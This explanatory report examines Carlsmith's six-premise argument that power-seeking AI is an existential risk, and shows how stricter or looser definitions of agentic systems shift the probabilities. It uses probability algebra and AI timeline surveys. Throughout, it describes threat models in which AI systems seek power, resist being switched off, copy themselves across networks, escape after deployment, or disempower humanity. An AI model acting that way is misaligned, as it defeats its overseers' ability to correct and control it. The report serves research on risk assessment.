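# How Stricter or Looser Definitions of Agentic AI Shift the Probabilities in the Argument for AI Existential Risk

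## The six-premise argument and the systems it counts

Some people who study artificial intelligence worry that humans could permanently lose control of very capable AI systems, and with it most of humanity's future potential. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, breaks this worry into six premises, assigns a probability to each and multiplies them. The premises concern only highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power over people would let them do. The probabilities therefore depend partly on how broadly one defines such systems.

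Two forecasters with identical views about the year 2070 can give different probabilities for advanced "agentic AI" because they define it differently. Suppose both give an 80 percent chance that somebody will by then be able to build an AI system that does research better than the best human scientists and plans its own experiments. Both also give a 50 percent chance that somebody will be able to build one that also understands human institutions well enough to work out what it could do with more money or more computers. If one forecaster counts any such system that plans, she will put the probability of agentic AI at 80 percent, while the other will put it at 50 percent if he counts only those that also understand their situation. The important question is whether this gap closes when each of them estimates how dangerous the systems they counted would be.

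The forecasting firm Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, to assign probabilities to Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith mentions in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that one of them gave two different forecasts under two definitions of "strategic awareness". The pair was distorting the median in Carlsmith's spreadsheet, so he averaged them. This was a reasonable way to handle the median, but the averaged forecast doesn't correspond to either definition.

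### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Each premise is a claim about what will be true by 2070, and he assigns each a credence, or subjective probability. The last column shows the running product, calculated from his credences.

| Premise | Content | Credence, given the premises above | Running product |
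|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65.0% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52.0% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
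| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, with damage of, say, more than $1 trillion in all | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

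Carlsmith rounds the product of the six credences, called the chain estimate here, to about 5 percent. In May 2022 he added a note putting his overall figure above 10 percent, but he left the six published credences as they were, so readers can't tell which of his credences had changed. He was unsure of the numbers from the start. When he used low-end and high-end values for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending, he says, on his mood and on which considerations were salient to him.

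Carlsmith's "incentives" include reasons to build things that nobody wants for their own sake. If people will pay for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood, then there are incentives to make flammable tables. The incentives premise can therefore hold even if nobody particularly wants planning agents, so long as the cheapest route to useful AI produces them. The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less harm than the disempowerment of everyone.

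The middle premises concern *misaligned power-seeking*, in which an AI system gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. A misaligned system competently pursues something its designers do not want, like an employee who cleverly steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation. Misalignment need not involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should supply. People may suffer badly, but the system isn't hacking into extra computers or resisting the engineers who come to fix it. A system is *practically PS-aligned* ("PS" for power-seeking) if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input it will in fact receive. This standard is weaker than safety on every physically possible input, since a system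 that would grab power in some situation still meets it if nobody ever puts the system in that situation. Whether a system meets the standard can therefore depend on how carefully people use it.

### Why each credence is conditional

The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability one should give to A on the supposition that B is true. The chance that both hold is P(B) × P(A | B). Applied repeatedly, this gives

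P(1 to 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5).

The formula is exact even when the premises depend on one another, as long as each premise's probability is conditional on all the premises before it. If someone instead estimates how likely each premise is on its own, the product is right only if the premises are independent, and they clearly aren't. Carlsmith says the probability of high-impact failures "goes up a lot" if the incentives and alignment premises are true, because people are then probably building systems that would seek power and that someone is tempted to deploy.

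In an appendix to the same work, Carlsmith restates the argument in three premises, without a separate one for incentives, and his credence in alignment difficulty drops from 40 to 35 percent. His view of alignment is unchanged, but the 40 percent assumes strong incentives to build APS systems and the 35 percent does not. He explains that without such incentives, a flawed system is less likely to seem attractive to deploy. If strong incentives have an 80 percent chance, and alignment difficulty has a 40 percent chance when they are present, then it must have about a 15 percent chance when they are absent, because 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 15 = 35. Nearly the same premise can therefore have quite different probabilities, depending on which premises come before it.

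The five premises after the timelines premise can be combined into one figure, the *conditional risk*, which is the probability of catastrophe through those premises, given that APS systems become feasible. With Carlsmith's credences, it is 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 7.9 percent. Multiplying this by his 65 percent credence in the timelines premise gives the chain estimate. Premises 2 to 4 mention APS systems, and the last two are about what those systems have done, so a new definition of "APS system" changes the claims to which all six credences apply.

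### What makes a system an APS system

Carlsmith explained the three conditions in a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. The capability condition picks out systems powerful enough to be dangerous if they go wrong. He included the other two because his argument depends on systems being able to notice that power is useful for their objectives and act on it.

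A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done at a high level, bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith lists scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion or manipulation. The "system" may be many smaller systems working together, but they should more or less fully automate the tasks. He does not require human-level ability at every task, let alone superintelligence.

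A system engages in *agentic planning* if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The standard example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. A machine's internal processes need only be similar enough to this that one can predict its behaviour in the same way. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and MuZero, which learns a model of a game in order to plan its moves. He also counts various self-driving cars, at least as he understood them in 2021. He excludes thermostats and forest fires. He leaves open whether AlphaStar counts. It plays the video game StarCraft with complex strategies over long stretches, but he could not say how far it was really weighing long-term consequences.

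Producing a plan is not enough for a system to qualify. If a user asks a text-predicting model like GPT-3 for an excellent business plan and it writes one, the model does not qualify unless it wrote the plan as a way of choosing outputs that promote some objective of its own. But systems that don't qualify individually can qualify together. In another of his examples, a company automates its chief executive with several systems: one predicts the earnings that a plan would bring, another generates plans that score well on that prediction, another predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and another assigns sub-tasks. None of these systems needs to be trying to raise the company's earnings, but the combination is. Whether the company has an APS system therefore depends on whether one counts the systems separately or together.

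A planning system has *strategic awareness* if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. As a rough test, it should be able to use those same models to answer questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as humans can. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board, and Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack it too.

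Strategic awareness is easy to confuse with situational awareness, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) discusses alongside it as a precondition. Situational awareness means that a system knows it is an AI and knows whether it is in training or in use. A system might understand what more computers would do for it without knowing whether it is being tested, so a definition that requires both kinds of awareness is stricter than Carlsmith's.

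### Three conditions, each a matter of degree

Each condition is a matter of degree, with no natural cutoff. "Some set of tasks" could mean hacking alone or nearly everything people do for a living. Planning could mean working towards a single action once somebody has assigned a task, or it could mean the open-ended pursuit of standing goals. Carlsmith requires only the first. A system's understanding of power could be as basic as a child's or as sophisticated as a statesman's.

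Each property can also vary independently of the others. A hacking system could have advanced capability, breaking into networks better than any human, and plan its break-ins, yet have almost no strategic awareness because its world model covers computer networks in great detail but hardly covers the people who own them. A language model could answer questions about politics and shutdown as well as an expert but make no use of the answers in deciding what to do. It would have the knowledge without the planning.

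The *threshold* is the level that a system must reach on all three conditions. Of two thresholds, one is *strict* and the other *loose* if every system that meets the strict one also meets the loose one. Systems that meet only the loose one are *in-between systems*. Some pairs of definitions can't be ordered this way. If one person requires broad capability but little awareness, and another requires the reverse, each counts systems the other leaves out, so neither threshold is stricter.

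People ordinarily use "agentic AI" much more loosely than this. *Lost in Definition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the term as increasingly applied to systems that can plan, act and operate over multiple steps with limited human supervision. It cites a survey of organisations in 116 countries, in which 35 percent had begun to use such systems. That description includes nothing about outperforming the best humans at any task or understanding why power is useful. With that meaning, the timelines premise is already true and is no longer a forecast.

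### Where Carlsmith put the threshold, and why

Carlsmith deliberately chose a fairly low capability threshold. He writes that he errs towards including weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening on their own or even in aggregate, and he tells readers to bear this in mind when they assign their overall probabilities. In a footnote, he describes this as a choice between necessary and sufficient conditions. A threshold is necessary for danger if no system below it is dangerous, and sufficient if every system above it is. His threshold leans towards the necessary side because he would rather count some harmless systems than miss dangerous ones. He has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and he is "skeptical that one exists".

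That scepticism seems right to overly cautious readers and worried ones alike because, as he says in the same passage, how much power a skill brings depends on the surrounding technology and society.

A program that can break into any bank when computer security is poor may be harmless when equally good programs guard the banks, so no fixed level of skill will separate dangerous systems from safe ones in both situations.

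If pressed for a more precise capability condition, Carlsmith would prefer the level of automation at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Substituting this for his own capability condition, while keeping those for planning and awareness, gives a strict threshold to compare with his loose one. He did not adopt it because he thinks less capable machines could also pose the threat. Replying to comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he called the timelines premise "fairly weak", in the logical sense that it takes little to make it true and that few of the catastrophes he has in mind would happen without it.

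A commenter in the same discussion warned that defining "existential risk from misaligned AI" narrowly moves some of the danger into another category, so the estimate falls and readers may feel safer than they should. It therefore helps to distinguish the chain estimate from the *total risk*, the probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI power-seeking whether or not the systems responsible meet a given threshold. Carlsmith makes this distinction, adding perhaps a percentage point or two to his 5 percent for scenarios that do not fit his premises.

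He thinks the choice of threshold matters little. Writing about capability in particular, he says readers who want more precise definitions should feel free to use them, since "the discussion doesn't depend heavily on the details". He is less comfortable about planning, and names muddy concepts in that area as one of his top candidates for how arguments like his might mislead. He also concedes that people who disagree over a single premise may be interpreting it differently, though he finds the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment less ambiguous.

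This is easy to accept as a remark about the reasoning, because the case for thinking that a planning system with bad objectives would find power useful is much the same whether the system can do five human jobs or all of them. It is harder to accept for the probabilities. Carlsmith invites readers to put their own forecast into the timelines premise, or even a different milestone of AI progress. A reader who changes the milestone but keeps Carlsmith's other five credences is multiplying probabilities based on two different definitions. On Carlsmith's figures, if a stricter threshold halved the 65 percent probability in the timelines premise, the conditional risk would have to double, from about 8 percent to about 16, to leave the chain estimate unchanged.

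## What probability theory requires when the threshold moves

A stricter threshold can only lower the probability that qualifying systems cause a catastrophe or leave it the same. Algebra alone can't determine whether the conditional risk rises enough to keep the chain estimate unchanged, because that depends on how dangerous the excluded systems are. Carlsmith doesn't work through this question, so the derivation below is this report's own.

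### Why a stricter threshold cannot raise the risk

Let T be any threshold. Let B(T) be the event that systems meeting T become possible and financially feasible to build by 2070. Let C(T) be the event that such systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 through misaligned power-seeking. Systems that nobody can build don't cause anything, so C(T) happens only if B(T) does. The probability that both happen is therefore just the probability of C(T), and the rule for conditional probabilities gives

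P(C(T)) = P(B(T)) × P(C(T) | B(T)).

P(B(T)) is the probability in the timelines premise, and P(C(T) | B(T)) is the conditional risk. For now, P(C(T)) can stand in for the chain estimate, although the two differ in one important case, which involves the alignment premise.

Now take a strict threshold S and a loose threshold L. If somebody can build a strict system, then somebody can build a system that meets the loose threshold, because the strict system is one. So P(B(S)) can't exceed P(B(L)). The same goes for catastrophes. If strict systems cause one, then systems meeting the loose threshold have caused one, so

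P(C(S)) ≤ P(C(L)).

The inequality holds for the same reason that a flood in Paris can't be more likely than a flood in France. The reason is easier to miss here because each side is a product of two numbers, and tightening the threshold usually raises one and lowers the other.

The gap between the two sides also has a definite meaning. A catastrophe that counts under the loose threshold but not under the strict one must be the work of in-between systems without any strict system taking part. Therefore

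P(C(L)) − P(C(S)) = P(in-between systems cause the catastrophe alone).

Suppose the loose threshold is Carlsmith's and the strict one also requires that machines can do nearly every human job. Carlsmith describes a system that is very good at hacking into new computers and copying itself, which could spread very widely without being good at much else. If copies of that system permanently disempowered humanity, only a forecaster using the loose threshold would count the catastrophe, even though the harm would be the same under either definition.

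Some catastrophes would involve both kinds of system. For example, a very general AI system might direct thousands of specialised hacking systems, when neither could succeed without the other. The equation above counts this example under both thresholds, because it follows the convention that C(T) happens if at least one system meeting T contributes to the catastrophe through misaligned power-seeking. One could instead require that the systems meeting T be enough to cause the catastrophe by themselves. This is arguably closer to Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, which concerns the combined effect of APS systems' power-seeking. The example would then count only under the loose threshold, and the gap would be larger. The inequality holds under either convention, because if the strict systems are enough by themselves, so is the larger group that includes them. It fails only if a forecaster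 uses one convention for the strict threshold and the other for the loose one.

Moving the threshold does not change total risk. For any threshold T, total risk is P(C(T)) plus the probability of a catastrophe in which every contributing system falls below T. Tightening the threshold shifts probability from the first term to the second, and loosening it shifts probability back. Every AI system meets the loosest possible threshold, so at that threshold P(C(T)) equals total risk. P(C(T)) therefore cannot exceed total risk at any threshold, which constrains Carlsmith's numbers.

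### What exact cancellation requires

The lower chance of building strict systems and the higher danger from them cancel exactly when P(C(S)) = P(C(L)). Writing each side as a product and rearranging gives

P(C(S) | B(S)) ÷ P(C(L) | B(L)) = P(B(L)) ÷ P(B(S)).

The conditional risk must rise by the same factor by which the probability of feasibility falls. In the earlier example of two forecasters, she gave 80 percent for "agentic AI" and he gave 50 percent, because only he required the systems to understand their situation. Their chain estimates agree if his conditional risk is 80/50, or 1.6, times hers. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe once her systems are feasible, he must give 16 percent for his, and both arrive at 8 percent.

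The effects cancel only if P(C(L)) and P(C(S)) are equal, so there must be no chance at all that in-between systems cause a catastrophe by themselves. Even if strict systems were ten times as dangerous as the in-between ones, the chain estimate would still fall a little when the threshold tightened. For the two forecasters to agree exactly, they must both think that a system which plans brilliantly but doesn't understand what it could do with money or computers will never disempower humanity without help from a system that does.

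Exact cancellation is also the most that a rise in conditional risk can achieve. Anything more would push P(C(S)) above P(C(L)).

To see where the rise comes from, divide the possible futures in which loose systems are feasible into two groups. In some of them strict systems are feasible too, and in the rest people can build only in-between systems. The loose threshold's conditional risk is a weighted average over these groups:

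P(C(L) | B(L)) = w × P(C(L) | B(S)) + (1 − w) × P(C(L) | B(L) and not B(S)),

where w = P(B(S)) ÷ P(B(L)). Tightening the threshold removes the futures with only in-between systems from the average. If those futures are comparatively safe, removing them raises the conditional risk. But tightening also changes what counts as a qualifying catastrophe in the futures that remain. If strict systems are feasible but in-between systems do all the damage, the catastrophe no longer counts, and this lowers the conditional risk.

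The conditional risk can therefore fall when the threshold becomes stricter, even if every strict system is at least as dangerous as every in-between one. This would happen if people deployed enormous numbers of in-between systems and only a few heavily guarded strict ones. A forecaster who expects that should lower both factors.

### Carlsmith's figures under other thresholds

The table below shows how Carlsmith's figures would change if a stricter threshold lowered his 65 percent for the timelines premise to 40 percent, or a looser one raised it to 95 percent. The 40 and 95 percent figures are invented for illustration.

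| Threshold | Probability in the timelines premise | Conditional risk needed for full cancellation | Chain estimate if the conditional risk stays at 7.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 40% | 12.8% | 3.2% |
| Carlsmith's | 65% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Looser | 95% | 5.4% | 7.5% |

Under the stricter threshold, keeping the chain estimate at 5.1 percent requires a conditional risk of 5.1/40, or about 12.8 percent. If the forecaster instead leaves the conditional risk at 7.9 percent, the chain estimate falls to 3.2 percent, which means she assigns about 2 percentage points to catastrophes that in-between systems cause alone.

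Leaving the conditional risk unchanged is a substantial claim, even though it may look cautious. There is a 65 − 40 = 25 percent probability that systems meeting the loose definition are feasible but systems meeting the strict one are not. Suppose that in-between systems, which meet only the loose definition, cause catastrophes on their own only in those futures. Dividing their contribution to the total risk, about 2 percentage points, by that 25 percent gives a risk of about 7.9 percent, the same as in futures with strict systems. The forecaster is therefore treating a world with nothing beyond in-between systems as being as dangerous as a world that also has far more capable ones. Few people who adopt a stricter threshold because they think weaker systems are safer would accept that.

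If she puts the risk in those futures at 2 percent instead, in-between systems account for half a percentage point. The strict chain estimate is then about 4.6 percent, and the conditional risk behind it is about 11.6 percent, so the higher conditional risk offsets most of the effect of the stricter definition. The size of the drop depends almost entirely on how much danger in-between systems pose, which is an empirical question.

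Now suppose she decides the strict systems are more dangerous than she thought and raises the conditional risk to 20 percent. Her chain estimate for the strict threshold becomes 8 percent, but her estimate for the loose one is still 5.1 percent. These can't both be right, since every catastrophe counted under the strict threshold also counts under the loose one. The inequality doesn't show which estimate is wrong. The 20 percent may be too high, or the original 5.1 percent may be too low, perhaps because the strict threshold made the danger easier to imagine. Real forecasts can be checked in a similar way, because *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* includes answers both to Carlsmith's premises and to a separate question about catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI).

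Loosening the threshold reverses the argument. If the timelines premise rises to 95 percent, the conditional risk can fall no lower than 5.4 percent. Otherwise the chain estimate would drop below 5.1 percent, which can't happen because the looser threshold still includes all the old systems. If the conditional risk falls only to 6 percent, the chain estimate rises to 5.7 percent, and the newly included systems account for the extra 0.6 points. If the conditional risk stays at 7.9 percent, the chain estimate rises to 7.5 percent.

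That last figure, 7.5 percent, exceeds the ceiling. Carlsmith's total risk is roughly 6 to 7 percent, including the point or two he adds for scenarios outside his premises. Someone who shares that view can't raise the timelines premise to 95 percent and leave the other five credences alone, because they would then be giving qualifying systems a larger chance of causing a catastrophe than they give to all AI systems together. The conflict is small, and Carlsmith calls his adjustment "especially unprincipled", so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, he doesn't mention this limit when he invites readers to substitute a different milestone.

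The adjustment has to move in the other direction too. If the stricter threshold lowers the chain estimate to 3.2 percent, a forecaster with the same total risk of 6 to 7 percent must allow 3 to 4 percentage points for everything outside the premises. If she keeps the old allowance of a point or two, her total estimate falls only because she redefined a term.

A worse mistake is to use different thresholds in different factors, because the product is then not the probability of any event the forecaster has described. Suppose the changes in her factors cancel exactly, so that the right answer is 5.1 percent at all three thresholds in the table. If she takes the timelines probability from the loose threshold and the conditional risk from the strict one, she gets 0.95 × 12.8 percent, or about 12.2 percent. The opposite combination gives 0.40 × 5.4 percent, or about 2.2 percent.

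Carlsmith's argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that systems pursuing many different problematic objectives will tend to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them. He warns that very weak versions of "planning" and "strategic awareness" may not justify this prediction, and that people can slip between weaker and stronger versions within one argument. For example, a reader can easily picture today's software when judging whether planning systems will exist, then switch to picturing a scheming strategist when judging what those systems will do.

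### Definitions that cannot be ordered

The inequality holds only if one threshold is stricter than the other in every respect. A disagreement about planning shows how easily this condition can fail. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, discussed planning with him in the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where Carlsmith collected his reviewers' responses.

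Garfinkel compares AlphaGo with and without its search procedure. With it, AlphaGo simulates the consequences of different moves before choosing one. Without it, a neural network turns the board position into a move in a single pass. Garfinkel thinks only the version with search plans in a strict sense, because it can make better decisions when given more time, without further training. He grants that on a looser conception a network might do something equivalent to simulation within a single pass, though he thinks it would need a huge number of layers. Another commenter expected that a large enough network, trained for long enough, would end up doing this. Carlsmith replied that his own conception was closest to Garfinkel's loose one. For him, it is enough that something like simulation happens and helps to determine the output in the right way.

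If a forecaster adopts Garfinkel's strict conception of planning and keeps Carlsmith's conditions for capability and strategic awareness, her threshold is stricter than Carlsmith's, so the derivation applies. The systems that meet his threshold but not hers are those that plan only within a single pass.

Consider two definitions of agentic AI that both keep Carlsmith's condition for strategic awareness. The search definition requires a system to search through possible actions before choosing one. The automation definition keeps Carlsmith's loose conception of planning but requires machines that can do nearly every human job. A specialised hacking system that searches through possible attacks before choosing one meets only the search definition. An enormous network that can do nearly every job but plans in a single pass meets only the automation definition. Neither definition is therefore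 stricter than the other.

Say she gives a 60 percent chance that systems meeting the search definition become feasible, and 40 percent for the automation definition. She gives a 3 percent chance to catastrophes that count under both definitions, 1 percent to those that count only under the search definition and 2.5 percent to those that count only under the automation definition. Then:

- under the search definition, the risk is 3 + 1 = 4 percent, with a conditional risk of about 6.7 percent;
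- under the automation definition, it is 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 percent, with a conditional risk of about 13.8 percent.

The systems less likely to become feasible have the higher probability of causing a catastrophe, and she has made no mistake. In general, the difference between two such estimates is the probability of catastrophes that count only under the first definition minus the probability of those that count only under the second, so it can be positive or negative. We therefore can't infer from a low timelines probability that a definition is stricter or that its chain estimate will be lower.

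Forecasters face this problem whenever they borrow a milestone from elsewhere. Carlsmith, for example, bases his timelines credence partly on a survey that asked experts when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That milestone requires much more capability than his own definition but doesn't explicitly require planning or strategic awareness. Carlsmith is wary of assuming that machines would need to plan to do every job, because he thinks claims that AI systems will need the same abilities as humans to do a given task have a poor track record. Much of his doubt about the incentives premise comes from the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do most tasks without together amounting to an APS system.

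A forecaster can compare such definitions by introducing a third that includes every system meeting either one. Both are stricter than the third, so its risk must be at least as high as each of theirs. In the example, the third definition's risk is 3 + 1 + 2.5 = 6.5 percent. The forecaster can then see which systems account for the difference instead of arguing about which definition is stricter.

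### Why the six-premise product can fall when the threshold loosens

Even when the thresholds are properly ordered, the product of the six premises' probabilities can behave differently from P(C(T)), because the alignment premise has a different logical form from the high-impact failures premise.

Adding harmless systems to the category can't make the high-impact failures premise false, because that premise requires only that some deployed APS systems misbehave. But adding them can affect the alignment premise, which depends on how hard aligned systems are to build compared with misaligned ones.

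Suppose some of the mushrooms in a forest are poisonous but look delicious, and safe ones are much harder to find. If the forest's boundary is extended to include a meadow full of ordinary edible mushrooms, all the poisonous ones are still there, but safe ones are no longer hard to find.

Let a(T) be the difficulty of building the easiest practically PS-aligned system that meets threshold T, and let m(T) be the difficulty of building the easiest misaligned one that still looks attractive. On this reading, the alignment premise is true when a(T) is much larger than m(T). A looser threshold gives developers more designs to choose from, so neither difficulty can rise. If the new systems are easy to align, a(T) falls and the premise may become false. But if they also include misaligned systems that are very easy to build, m(T) falls too and the premise may remain true.

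Carlsmith gives reasons to expect the category to contain both safe and dangerous systems. He argues that people can more easily predict and correct the behaviour of less capable systems, and that such systems have more reason to cooperate because they would struggle to take and keep power. In his example, an APS system that is good at one kind of scientific research but bad at hacking, persuasion and military strategy seems much less dangerous than a more general system and about as useful for curing cancer. But he warns that a specialised scientific system could design a new virus. A loose threshold could easily include many systems that are simple to align and a few that are not.

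Here is how this could distort the product. Under a strict threshold, let the six credences be 40, 80, 65, 65, 40 and 95 percent, which gives 5.1 percent. Now loosen the threshold so that the timelines credence rises from 40 to 65 percent. Because the category now includes many specialised systems that are easy to align, the credence in alignment difficulty falls from 65 to 20 percent. If the others stay the same, the product is

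0.65 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 2.6 percent.

The estimate has halved, although the strict systems are as dangerous as before. They still have at least a 5.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and every strict system also meets the loose threshold, so P(C(L)) must be at least 5.1 percent too.

The two figures are consistent because 2.6 percent is the probability that all six premises are true under the loose threshold, and a catastrophe can happen even if a premise is false. In some futures developers can easily build safe, specialised systems, which makes the alignment premise false, but somebody deploys a dangerous general system anyway. In this example, those futures must account for at least half of the 5.1 percent.

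Carlsmith acknowledges the general point when he calls estimates from his premises lower bounds. The product of his six premises leaves out some catastrophes from APS systems. For example, a system might escape even though nobody found it attractive to deploy, or scientists might build one out of curiosity without strong incentives. He treats these omissions as a small correction at his own threshold, but they can be as large as the estimate itself when the threshold changes.

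The incentives premise doesn't have this problem. If there are strong incentives to build and deploy systems that meet the strict threshold, then there are strong incentives to build and deploy systems that meet the loose one, since any system that meets the strict threshold also meets the loose one. But loosening the threshold doesn't have to raise every credence apart from the one in alignment difficulty, because a conditional credence can fall even when the claim itself becomes easier to satisfy. Suppose that strict systems have a 40 percent chance of becoming feasible and a 20 percent overall chance of causing high-impact failures. Under a looser threshold, those figures might become 80 and 24 percent. The overall probability of high-impact failures would rise from 20 to 24 percent, but their probability given feasibility would fall from 50 to 30 percent.

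A forecaster can repair the alignment premise by asking whether there is *at least one* kind of APS system that people have strong reasons to deploy and that is much harder to align than to make superficially attractive. If the existing kinds stay the same, adding more can't turn this premise from true to false. But it is weaker than Carlsmith's premise, so his 65 percent estimate for high-impact failures would no longer apply. The troublesome kind might be rare, or people might mostly use something safer.

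Alternatively, she could drop the intermediate premises and estimate P(C(T) | B(T)) directly. This restores the inequality because C(T) includes every catastrophe that qualifying systems cause. But Carlsmith points out that a single number makes it easy to forget that catastrophe may require many separate things to go wrong.

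## How the threshold changes the chance that qualifying systems are built

The timelines premise is less sensitive to the threshold than it looks from forecasts of advanced AI. Those forecasts can shift by decades when the milestone changes, but much of the shift comes from how researchers word their questions. A difference of a few years also hardly changes the probability that qualifying systems are built by 2070.

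### Forecasts for different milestones

Carlsmith put the timelines premise at 65 percent in 2021 and listed a 2017 survey of AI experts among his data points. Depending on how the question was asked, the median expert gave a probability of more than 30 or more than 50 percent that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. For the full automation of labour by the same year, the figures were 3 or 10 percent. Carlsmith calls these views "notably inconsistent" and gives the exact numbers little weight. Choosing between them could still change the result of his argument, because a reader who put 3 percent into the timelines premise would get a final estimate of at most 3 percent, below the chain estimate of 5.1 percent, even if she thought catastrophe was certain once the systems were feasible.

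The research group AI Impacts has kept running this survey and defines both milestones on its wiki. The first is reached when AI can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is reached when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the newest results, from 1,580 researchers surveyed in December 2024. The table shows the year by which each group thought each milestone had a 50 percent chance of being feasible.

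| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These dates are in the wrong order, because machines that can do every task a nurse does can do the nurse's job. The automation of every occupation therefore can't come later than the automation of every task. The survey researchers don't know why the gap is so large, according to Portfolio, though differences in definition and wording may account for part of it. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of technical problems, while "every occupation" makes them think of judges and priests. Whatever the cause, the 56-year gap can't measure how much harder the second milestone is to reach.

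*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mentions the 69-year gap but makes the earlier milestone less demanding than the one the surveyed researchers were asked about. It describes the milestone as carrying out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. On that description the gap would make sense, because doing most jobs adequately is much easier than doing all of them better than people.

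Even for a single milestone, forecasts can depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks half its respondents how likely the milestone is by a given year, and asks the rest in what year it will reach a given probability. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both question forms and both milestones into one summary, which gives a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The year 2070 falls between those dates, so the summary shows only that the probability for the timelines premise is between 20 and 80 percent.

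The forecasting platform Metaculus has separate questions about when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. In July 2026 it listed September 2027 for the weaker milestone and November 2030 for the stronger, each based on about 1,800 forecasters. To meet the stronger milestone, a single system must, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, and assemble a model car from instructions.

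Here the stricter milestone does come later, but the three-year gap would barely change the timelines premise in Carlsmith's argument, which depends on how likely a milestone is to be reached by 2070. The ranges Metaculus gives for the two dates end in 2029 and 2036, more than three decades before 2070, so a forecaster who accepted them would give both milestones a high probability of being reached by then. The AI Impacts dates, by contrast, fall on either side of 2070, so choosing between them moves the premise from above 50 percent to below it.

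A later date also leaves less time for a catastrophe. If qualifying systems became feasible only in 2065, misaligned, power-seeking systems would have five years to disempower humanity before Carlsmith's 2070 deadline. A stricter threshold can therefore hold down the conditional risk even if the systems are just as dangerous. A forecaster who expects systems that meet a strict threshold to arrive in the 2060s should allow for this before raising her estimate of the conditional risk.

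None of these milestones matches the APS threshold, because they leave out planning and strategic awareness. An agent that is very good at hacking but can't assemble a model car would fail the stronger Metaculus question and might still be dangerous. Metaculus also requires that a system exist and that somebody announce it, while Carlsmith's timelines premise can be true even if nobody ever builds an APS system.

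Another milestone on Carlsmith's list is "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He cites a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that gives it a probability of more than 65 percent by 2070. If the threshold required APS systems to be transformative in this sense, no catastrophe on Carlsmith's list could fall below it, because a machine takeover would itself be such a change. The effects of tightening would then cancel exactly, but only by definition. Carlsmith rejects this milestone as a threshold because the transformation is "the result, not the cause".

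All the dates may also be too late. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much less than happened. AI experts came closer but also expected too little, and mostly only AI company leaders expected slightly too much. Eighteen months is a short record for judging forecasts for 2070, but if forecasters keep underestimating progress, correcting for this should raise the probability of the timelines premise most under strict thresholds, because under loose ones it has little room left to rise.

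### Why people might build planners

Even if APS systems are feasible, people will have strong incentives to build them only if planning and strategic awareness help with something people want, or come with it. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect this and puts most weight on usefulness. Choosing actions by modeling their consequences is a powerful way to get a particular result in a complicated, unfamiliar setting, especially with few chances to learn from mistakes. Selling a new product is a task of this kind, and so is much of the work it involves, such as gathering information and managing a budget. A system that understands how people will react should do such work better.

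His second reason is that planners may be the most efficient systems to build with current techniques. For most useful tasks, developers may lack the data to train a dedicated system. They might do better to train one agent with a broad understanding of the world and then adapt it to each task with a little further training. Current techniques also make strategic awareness hard to avoid, because developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes information about money, governments and off switches.

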